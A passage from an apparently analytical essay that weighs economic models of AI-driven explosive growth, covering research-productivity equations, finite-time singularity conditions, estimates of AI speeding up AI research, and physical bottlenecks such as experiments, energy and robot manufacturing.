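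Farboodi and colleagues prove that this can happen even if tasks are strong complements, data has steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Nordhaus needed an elasticity of substitution above 1, but they don't, because capital and labour are perfect substitutes *within* each task in their model. Once machines can do every task well enough, it no longer matters how poorly tasks substitute for one another.

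Several assumptions produce this result:

- With enough data, machines can do every task, and more data always makes them better at it.
- Data never goes out of date.
- People can keep turning output into more capital, with no limit from land, energy or materials.
- Tasks are symmetrical, so no task is much harder to automate than the rest.

Farboodi and colleagues argue that the last assumption makes little difference to the growth result. The first and third seem much more doubtful. A robot may need more than extra examples to rewire an old house, and no real economy can grow past every physical limit. The result is better evidence of strong feedback than of output ever approaching infinity.

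They also describe an economy in which a data-rich core, such as software, improves quickly but shares little useful data with other industries. Capital flows to the core, which can delay automation everywhere else. But their formula implies that better machines in the core make automating other industries harder to justify only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, software becomes so plentiful that the next dollar of capital is worth more elsewhere, and automation spreads sooner.

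### Which assumption separates the forecasts?

The cautious estimates mostly cover the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Simon Bunel question some of his choices and get 0.7 points. Over the decade, these add up to gains of about 1% and 7%. The formula above, with σ = 0.5 and nobody moving, gives the same gains if roughly 1% and 7% of the economy becomes free, whereas the explosive models assume that machines take over nearly everything.

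Jones and Tonetti's own simulations cover a longer period and include the automation of research. In one, machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, their past rate across American business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people by 9.5% a year, the rate in the computer industry.

| Model | What machines take over | σ between tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
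| Jones and Tonetti, business pace | More tasks at the historical pace | 0.3 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | More tasks at the computer industry's pace | 0.3 | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040, unbounded output by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers | All work | Not a constraint | Growth above 30% if workers cost $15,000 and saving is 20% |
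| Farboodi and colleagues, fixed capital | Nearly all tasks, ever more slowly | Below 1 | Finite growth |
| Farboodi and colleagues, growing capital | All tasks in finite time | Any | Unbounded output in finite time |

The first two rows have the same elasticity and saving rate, yet one gives growth of 2.5% and the other an explosion. They differ in how fast machines improve, and therefore in how fast machines take over tasks. A low elasticity slows growth in both simulations but doesn't determine which path the economy follows.

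Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to whether people treat weak links as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, argues more precisely that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It reports a later version of the simulations, with σ at 0.2, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around 2030.

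His point about the elasticity is right, but his evidence for the date is weak. He extrapolates from METR's measurements of AI agents, which mainly concern software, and from a few research demonstrations of dexterous robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor replies that not all of these are necessary for growth. That seems fair for kindergarten classes, but an economy building data centres and factories needs electricians.

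Erdil and Besiroglu judge most objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth, including regulation, slow automation and AI too unreliable to work unsupervised. They note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans. They think full automation might take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. A 10,000-fold rise in output would average 30% growth a year if spread over 35 years, but only 12% over 80 years.

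Several objections that are each "unlikely" to hold can together create serious doubt, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that many of them depend on σ and so tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and σ were one third, full use of AI would raise output about eightfold, even if everyone moved to the remaining work. That growth would be explosive only if it happened within eight years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

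In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will one day automate every task and one in which 3% of tasks always need people grow almost identically for the next 75 years. Progress in robotics would show which of the two we are in much earlier than GDP would.

If thinking becomes nearly free but nothing else does, and thinking accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by 19% to 125%, according to the table of one-off gains. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2 to 8 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost would end. It could continue only if cheap thinking also kept improving the technology that people and machines use for everything else.

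## Under what conditions would technology improve without limit?

Whether cheap thinking could keep improving technology depends on how much progress extra researchers bring. Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA/dt* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves, *L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponents describe two obstacles to research:

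- λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they repeat each other's work and get in each other's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once technology is four times better.

If the number of researchers is constant and β is above zero, technology's percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. If their number grows at a rate *n*, technology eventually grows at a rate of λ × *n*/β. The supply of human researchers therefore limits how fast technology can grow, and cheap machine intelligence is supposed to remove that limit.

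### When machines do the research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models adapt this equation to AI. They use *A* for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given amount of computing can do. If machines do all the research and *C* is the computing devoted to it, the supply of research labour is *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

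*dA/dt* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

Better software now increases the supply of researchers, which adds λ to the exponent. If computing stays fixed, the growth of efficiency depends on *r*. When *r* is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. When *r* is below 1, its percentage growth rate falls over time. When *r* is above 1 (λ is greater than β), the growth rate keeps rising and efficiency passes every finite level before a definite date, which is called a *finite-time singularity*.

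If efficiency starts out growing at a rate *g*, that date is 1/((*r* − 1) × *g*) years away. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) derives an equivalent result. The table assumes a starting rate that would triple efficiency in a year (*g* = ln 3, or about 1.1), which is roughly the pace that price data suggest for algorithms.

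| *r* | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years | Years to a hundredfold gain | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14x | 42x | 16 | Never |
| 0.8 | 41x | 330x | 6.9 | Never |
| 1 | 243x | 59,000x | 4.2 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2,900x | Unlimited | 3.4 | After 9.1 years |
| 1.5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 | After 1.8 years |

"Without limit" can therefore refer to how high technology rises or how soon it gets there. In this equation, technology has no ceiling at any value of *r*, so even at 0.5 it would eventually pass any given level. A value above 1 changes how soon that happens. But the lack of a ceiling follows from the form of the equation, not from evidence about the world.

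The fourth column matters most for the price of intelligence. If software does 100 times as much work with the same computing, and computing costs the same, the cost of that work falls by 99%. This takes about seven years with *r* at 0.8 and a little over three with *r* at 1.1. Human-level work could therefore go from costing as much as a human worker to nearly free whether *r* is above or below 1.

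### Estimates of *r*

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can measure both growth rates at least roughly, and if the ratio is above 1, *r* is above 1 too.

Computer chips have the best-known record. The philosopher David Thorstad cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because chips improved much faster than ideas got harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so it rose roughly 3 million-fold over those 43 years. Research effort had to grow about 7% a year to keep transistor counts growing at about 35% (both as continuous rates). The ratio of transistor growth to research growth is about 5, and if λ is 1, *r* is about 1.8.

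This shows that research productivity can fall sharply even when *r* is high. It doesn't show that chips designing better chips will soon lead to a singularity, because much of the research effort went into equipment and factories, which faster software can't replace.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the ratio for AI software at about 1. They divide the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by the logarithm of a threefold yearly rise in research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If the ratio is 1, *r* is also 1, which is the threshold.

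That result is fragile because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows *r* for the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming the same threefold rise in research effort and a λ of 1.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5x | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Initial training, frontier models | 2.5x | 0.8 | 0.8 |
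| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3x | 1 | 1 |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With the tenfold estimate, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the equation gives a singularity, but with the 2.5-fold estimate it gives ever slower growth.

All these values may also be too high, because they describe a period in which researchers and the computing they used for experiments grew together. Better software would multiply the machine researchers but wouldn't give them more chips to experiment on. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers therefore contribute a third of research effort, λ is 1/3 instead of 1, and with β still at 1, *r* drops to 0.33. It would drop less if better software also meant that experiments needed less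 computing.

In practice, the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth in computing can sustain exponential progress even when *r* is well below 1. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 1, *r* is 0.5, but software efficiency would eventually grow 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as computing. Sustaining that rate indefinitely would require the supply of new chips to keep growing.

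### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler model in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years when researchers work at a constant pace, and that machines then take over the research. After two years the machines are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to four years, by which time the machines have doubled in speed an infinite number of times.

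In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He also notes that it implies Moore's law would predict its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity can occur even if the machines don't double in speed each time. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times and so on, the intervals still add up to a finite total, about 3.3 years if the first takes two. But if the second generation is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times, the fourth four times and so on, the total grows without limit, so the singularity never comes.

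In practice, the intervals between doublings cannot keep shrinking, because machines need some minimum time to design, make and test a new chip. The table shows Solomonoff's example with a minimum doubling time of three months.

| Years since machines took over | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2x | 2x |
| 3 | 4x | 4x |
| 3.5 | 8x | 8x |
| 3.75 | 16x | 16x |
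| 4 | Unlimited | 32x |
| 5 | n/a | 512x |
| 10 | n/a | 540 million x |

If each doubling of speed takes at least three months, speed is only 32 times higher at year 4 and then rises 16-fold a year. This minimum removes the singularity but barely delays the fall in the price of intelligence. If the faster machines cost no more to run, thinking becomes a hundred times cheaper within four and a half years, compared with just under four years without the minimum. The three-month figure is only an illustration. With a one-year minimum, speed would only double each year after the second year, and the hundredfold gain would take about eight years.

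### Ord's theorem about generation time

Ord turns this example into a general result. He objects to the standard equation because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in software immediately made the next gain easier. But developers have to finish a better system before it can help them build another. He calls the time for one round of this process the *generation time*.

Even in a continuous model, growth can be faster than exponential without having a singularity. If technology improves at a speed *f*(*A*), the time it takes to go from *A*₀ to infinity is

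*t*\* = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs only if this total is finite. It is finite for *A*^1.001 but not for *A* × log *A*, although both grow faster than *A*. The rate *A* × log *A* would result if each machine researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another.

Kurzweil preferred this second form. It produces *doubly exponential* growth, in which the logarithm of technology grows exponentially. If technology started at 10 and its logarithm doubled every year, it would go to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion, but it would always be finite. Kurzweil thought long-run data already showed this pattern. He found a mathematical singularity unlikely, because a finite world couldn't easily yield infinite knowledge.

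In a continuous model, this kind of growth occupies a narrow band between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord shows that it becomes the normal case of faster-than-exponential growth once each round takes time. Suppose round number *i* takes a time *T*ᵢ and improves technology by an amount Δ*A*ᵢ. There is a singularity if, and only if,

- the total time *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and
- the total improvement Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite.

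If the rounds of improvement take infinite total time, only finitely many finish before any given date, so their gains add up to a finite amount. If the total time is finite, all the rounds finish by a definite date, and technology improves without limit by then if their gains add up to infinity.

Huge gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they take infinitely long in total, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies technology by a huge factor. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, their total length is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough for a singularity.

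Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A new method of making chips can take decades, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping. He expects growth to speed up while machines replace people and generation times get shorter. When generation times can't get any shorter, he expects growth to settle at a fast exponential rate, then level off as technology approaches some ceiling.

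The argument rules out very little that would matter in practice. If AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone make in a decade, even though the equations would contain no singularity. Exponential growth driven by machines could still be far faster than any in economic history.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a different way. He defines a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, as the extra research productivity from a small improvement in AI divided by the amount that further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or chips can speed up this growth only up to a limit. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effects can grow at most 1.5-fold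 per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much a company spends.

### An explosion of cheap labour

Because *A* measures efficiency, a singularity in the standard equation means that more machines run on the same chips, or that the same number run faster. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". It isn't an explosion of intelligence, because the machines never have to become cleverer than the human researchers they replace.

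The price definition of the Singularity describes the same event in terms of what buyers pay for intelligence. As *A* rises, an hour of human-level work needs proportionally fewer operations, and if *A* could reach infinity, the computing cost of that hour would reach zero. The models therefore support a link between cheap intelligence and technology that improves without limit, without requiring Good's ultraintelligent machine. But they also assume much of what they are meant to explain, because *L* = *C* × *A* holds only if machines can already do all the research.

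Whether a large number of ordinary minds is enough for a singularity depends largely on λ. Good and Vinge expected something smarter than people to transform the world, and someone who doubts that numbers alone are enough can assume that λ is close to zero. Extra researchers would then add almost nothing, *r* would be close to 1 − β, and cheap labour alone could not produce a singularity. Ord regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because machine researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, not just more efficient, and would presumably do so if that produced larger gains.

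Hutter makes a related distinction between a *speed explosion*, in which computing power rises rapidly, and an *intelligence explosion*. If everything in a society of simulated people sped up together, its members would notice no change, but outsiders would soon be unable to follow what the simulated people were doing. The outsiders' situation is close to Vinge's idea of a future that people can't understand, even though nobody in the simulation has become smarter.

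An infinite value can also reflect a limited improvement. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way, so it could become infinite for the kinds of task in the test while the machine still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Unlimited efficiency might likewise let machines solve any problem whose answers a computer can check, making thinking free in mathematics, without improving other work such as management, where thinking would still be expensive.

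### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth can keep accelerating long enough for self-improving machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this strong version of the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. His best example is a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population, as the data then suggested, and predicted an infinite population in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

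He also argues that ideas get harder to find for any researcher, human or machine, because the difficulty lies in the problems. A small loss of productivity per round would then become very large over many rounds. The loss does compound, but so does the number of machine researchers, and the outcome depends on which compounds faster. His semiconductor figure implies that each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. At that rate, each doubling in Solomonoff's example would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the singularity would come in about year 4.7 instead of year 4.

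Some fields have not progressed the way semiconductors have. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. If AI software resembled drugs more than chips, its progress would slow down no matter how many machines worked on it.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the models. Thorstad notes that an algorithm can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the running time disappeared and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would be only ten times faster. The standard equation doesn't include such a limit. He adds that physical resources and the laws of physics will also slow growth, and most people who use these models agree.

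His last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The objection is also much weaker against a labour explosion, which needs only more work from each chip. It remains a good objection to inferring godlike machines directly from unlimited cheap labour.

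The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, though not vastly cleverer than an average person, designed a computer while others designed nothing comparable. Thorstad persuasively replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Ord's mathematics supports him. A singularity depends on the whole future course of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can prove that one is coming or rule one out.

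### Naam's argument from difficulty, and Gwern's reply

The writer Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. Suppose it grows with the square of that intelligence, and a team with an intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2. That machine can manage twice the difficulty, so it can only build a successor with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own.

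The blogger Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right as it stands, because the machine could match itself at once by copying itself. Gwern suggests a more sensible reading, in which each extra unit of intelligence takes more computing than the last. On that reading, we can put Naam's assumption into the same form as Jones's. If the total work needed to reach intelligence *I* is *I*², and a machine's yearly work is proportional to *I*, then intelligence rises by the same amount every year. This corresponds to an *r* of 0, where growth neither runs away nor stops.

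Gwern's other replies mostly concern what this calculation leaves out:

- A machine that does useful work can earn or obtain more computing, so its resources needn't stay fixed.
- Small advantages can decide contests. A chess engine with an expected score of 94% per game against the world champion would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.
- Brains show diminishing returns too. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and don't seem 113 times as clever, yet they have remade the planet.
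- Millions or billions of human-level minds running on ordinary devices would deserve the name "Singularity" through sheer numbers.

The last reply is close to the price definition, and Naam's argument doesn't apply to it, because copying a mind doesn't require solving a harder design problem. But λ limits how much the copies help technology. Gwern shows that Naam hasn't ruled out large changes, but doesn't show that they will happen.

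### How strongly does AI speed up AI research in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. They ask whether AI has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which its progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation follows an improvement once round the loop:

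- A 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
- A given rise in research effort produces an equal rise in efficiency, because the ratio λ/β is about 1.

The loop sustains itself only if the 6.5 points raise research effort at least another 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

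Productivity rises by an estimated 9% or so per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Evidence from that time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

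Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

The result could also shift the other way if algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, instead of threefold. That would make λ/β about 2.1 and lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, so the loop would already sustain itself, but the gains from METR's survey would still fall short. The published conclusion that AI hasn't reached the threshold is probably right, but it depends on two numbers that could each be wrong by a factor of two.

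In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) published the views of two of its nine authors, who call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The average of 9% may hide a recent increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

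All of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in impressive results. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since an AI can write many lines that a careful engineer would have avoided. OpenAI's figure is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments instead, but a 100-fold rise could have started from almost nothing. Recent tests of AI research show mixed results. Models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they solve few complicated debugging problems.

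### Could an acceleration stop by itself?

AI helps most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" rather than a lasting acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. The spurt would then be over until AI learned to improve the other process.

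The advantages of better algorithms may also appear only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the computing available for training. Machine researchers could then discover excellent methods that nobody had the chips to use. In that case, software alone would not make technology improve without limit, whatever the initial value of *r*.

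Burtsev's model likewise allows the reproduction number to rise above 1 for a while and fall back as a line of research runs out. The number might also rise above 1 for the whole industry while staying below 1 at each company. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements at that company and another 0.6 at its rival, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.6, so its progress would fade, but together they have one of 1.2. A company that measured only its own research could conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself when the industry was already accelerating.

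## Which experiments, materials and physical limits would still bind?

The inputs in the equations for self-improving technology are mostly researchers and chips, but many sciences also need laboratories, patients, factories and time. In his WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) accuses believers in the Singularity of "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything already published, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and the experiments that would produce them can run no faster than the cell's metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

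Simulation reduces the need for experiments less than one might hope. Kelly points out that a model can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, so someone still has to check against reality whether the omission mattered. He expects AI to speed up science significantly, but not to produce instant results.

### How long do experiments take?

Kelly's objection has least force in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, and in most software, where a computer can test a program in seconds. It has much more force in these cases:

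| Work | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, after scientists published the virus's genome | 2 days |
| Making and testing the vaccine, up to American authorisation | 11 months |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona, from announcement to volume production | about 4.5 years |
| The Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | about 14 years |

If designing the vaccine had taken no time, people would have received it two days sooner. This comparison slightly understates how much thinking mattered, since the design relied on years of earlier research. Eleven months was also exceptionally fast, because an ordinary drug spends years in human trials.

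Some delays come from rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a key American regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a wait that a legislature could shorten but a cleverer chemist could not.

Altman imagines that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. That schedule leaves no time to build another collider, so the answers would have to be in data that physicists already have. Physicists have plenty of theories about what lies beyond the known particles but lack the measurements to choose between them.

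### Can better minds get round the waiting?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computing. It still thinks that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. It gives several replies to objections like Kelly's:

- Progress overall depends on the average field, so fast fields can make up for slow ones.
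- Researchers could get more out of old data, and could replace some experiments with good simulations in fields such as materials science and robotics.
- If experiments are scarce, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing and analysing them.
- People, and later robots, could run many more experiments at once.

The point about averages is weaker than the others. A hundred years of progress in number theory doesn't cure cancer, and Baumol's cost disease can shrink the fast fields' share of the economy, as the paper mentions in a footnote. Better choice of experiments seems the strongest reply, because many trials now fail for reasons a more careful analysis might have caught. Running experiments in parallel helps when there are many candidates to test, but not when each step depends on the result of the last. Nor can researchers shorten a trial that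 follows patients for five years, unless they find an earlier measurement that predicts the outcome.

Using a version of Jones's equation, the paper also estimates that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. It rounds this up to 1,000-fold and multiplies by ten to allow for physical bottlenecks, which gives 10,000-fold. In its conservative forecast, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade, which is far more than needed.

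The allowance for physical bottlenecks depends on how thinking and equipment combine. In a footnote, the paper writes total research effort as

*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

where *C* is cognitive work and *P* is physical work and equipment. With *P* fixed, speeding up progress tenfold at the outset takes an 80-fold increase in thinking, compared with 22-fold if equipment didn't matter. But this formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking could never raise research effort more than 3.3-fold. With the paper's allowance for duplicated effort (a λ of 0.75), progress would be only 2.5 times as fast.

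In another footnote, the paper considers the possibility that progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. A 10 million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that its argument is no longer clear under that assumption.

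Amodei also expects something between instant progress and hardly any effect. He thinks the effect varies by task and field, and that AI could direct people and equipment as well as analyse data. *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes his forecast that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speed-up looks possible if the number of laboratories grows along with the number of AI researchers. If the number of laboratories stayed fixed, a speed-up of a few times seems more likely. The outcome therefore depends largely on how fast an economy with nearly free intelligence could build new laboratories.

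### Robots that build robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* answers with an "industrial explosion", in which AI would first design robots and manage the people who build them. Once robots were dexterous enough, they would run the whole supply chain themselves, as in Altman's argument.

Robots would also have to become cheap. Manufacturers have often found that the price of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called a *learning curve*. If that percentage is 20%, and the total rises by a factor of *n*, the new price is

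*P* = *P*₀ × 0.8^(log₂ *n*)

The paper assumes that manufacturers have made about 100,000 humanoid robots so far. A 100,000-fold increase in that total is 16.6 doublings, which would cut the price by about 97.5%, from $100,000 to about $2,500 per robot. By that point factories would be making a billion robots a year, roughly ten times the number of cars made each year.

The 20% learning rate comes from solar panels, but the paper's own solar figures imply a faster rate. Panel prices fell more than 200-fold while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold, a drop of about 27% per doubling of capacity. At that rate the robot would cost $500, which is hard to believe for a machine full of motors and sensors. At 10% it would cost about $17,000. As a rough check, a car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid robot, so a robot with the same price per kilogram as a $30,000 car would cost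 $3,000.

If the price of a robot body fell to $2,500, bodies would limit growth much less. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives growth of about 8% a year with a $100,000 body, and about 70% with a $2,500 body and $2,000 of chips. However, the learning curve lowers the price only as more robots are made, so somebody has to buy the expensive early ones.

### How quickly could output double?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates its doubling times in two ways. One uses construction times, which are one to three years for high-tech factories and power stations. If a set of automated factories working at full capacity can build an equal set in two years, and three-quarters of their capacity goes to this, the stock of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

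The other estimate is based on what a robot could earn. A robot that works almost around the clock does about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so in a job that pays $50,000 a year it could earn $250,000. After $25,000 in annual running costs, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months. If owners spent all that income on more robots, the number of robots could double in the same time.

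These returns would shrink as robots competed with each other and wages fell. A fast payback also shows only that owners could afford more robots, not that factories could make them that quickly, so the construction estimate is the better guide to the early years. The paper mentions that fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, as a hint of what self-copying machines might eventually do, but copying robots would also require building chip factories.

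*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the fastest rate at which the whole industrial system could copy itself if robots did all the work and technology stayed the same. Binder calculates this rate from the equipment each industry holds and the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. For example, steel production needs ore and electricity, while a power station needs steel and machinery.

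In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer account of the calculation, he adds the obstacles one at a time. The table gives his results for factories that run day and night with realistic breaks for maintenance.

| Obstacle added | Growth rate (continuous, per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None, and labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 0.79 | 11 months |
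| Poorer ores, and a switch away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Waiting for construction and deliveries | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

No single obstacle stops the growth, but together the obstacles more than double the doubling time. Binder's article says that robots and chips costing ten times as much wouldn't slow growth significantly. That is too strong, because in the longer account these higher costs lengthen the doubling time in the second row from 11 months to 18.

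### The slowest steps

Today's economy makes too little machinery for this kind of growth. Machinery is about 1% of American output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing economy Binder describes. He expects machine tools to be scarce at first and the prices of physical goods to rise. Total output would take several years to double even if AGI arrived today.

Electricity generation would be among the slowest parts of the economy to grow. In Binder's model, it takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Current solar panels also take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. An economy that ran only on such panels couldn't double in less than about eight months, even if everything else were free.

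He expects only oil to run short, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Metal ores would get poorer, but mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs would do little to slow the rest of the economy. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about a year and a half, before counting delays and consumption.

Construction can be much faster than the one to two years that most factories need. Binder reports that Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives ten months.

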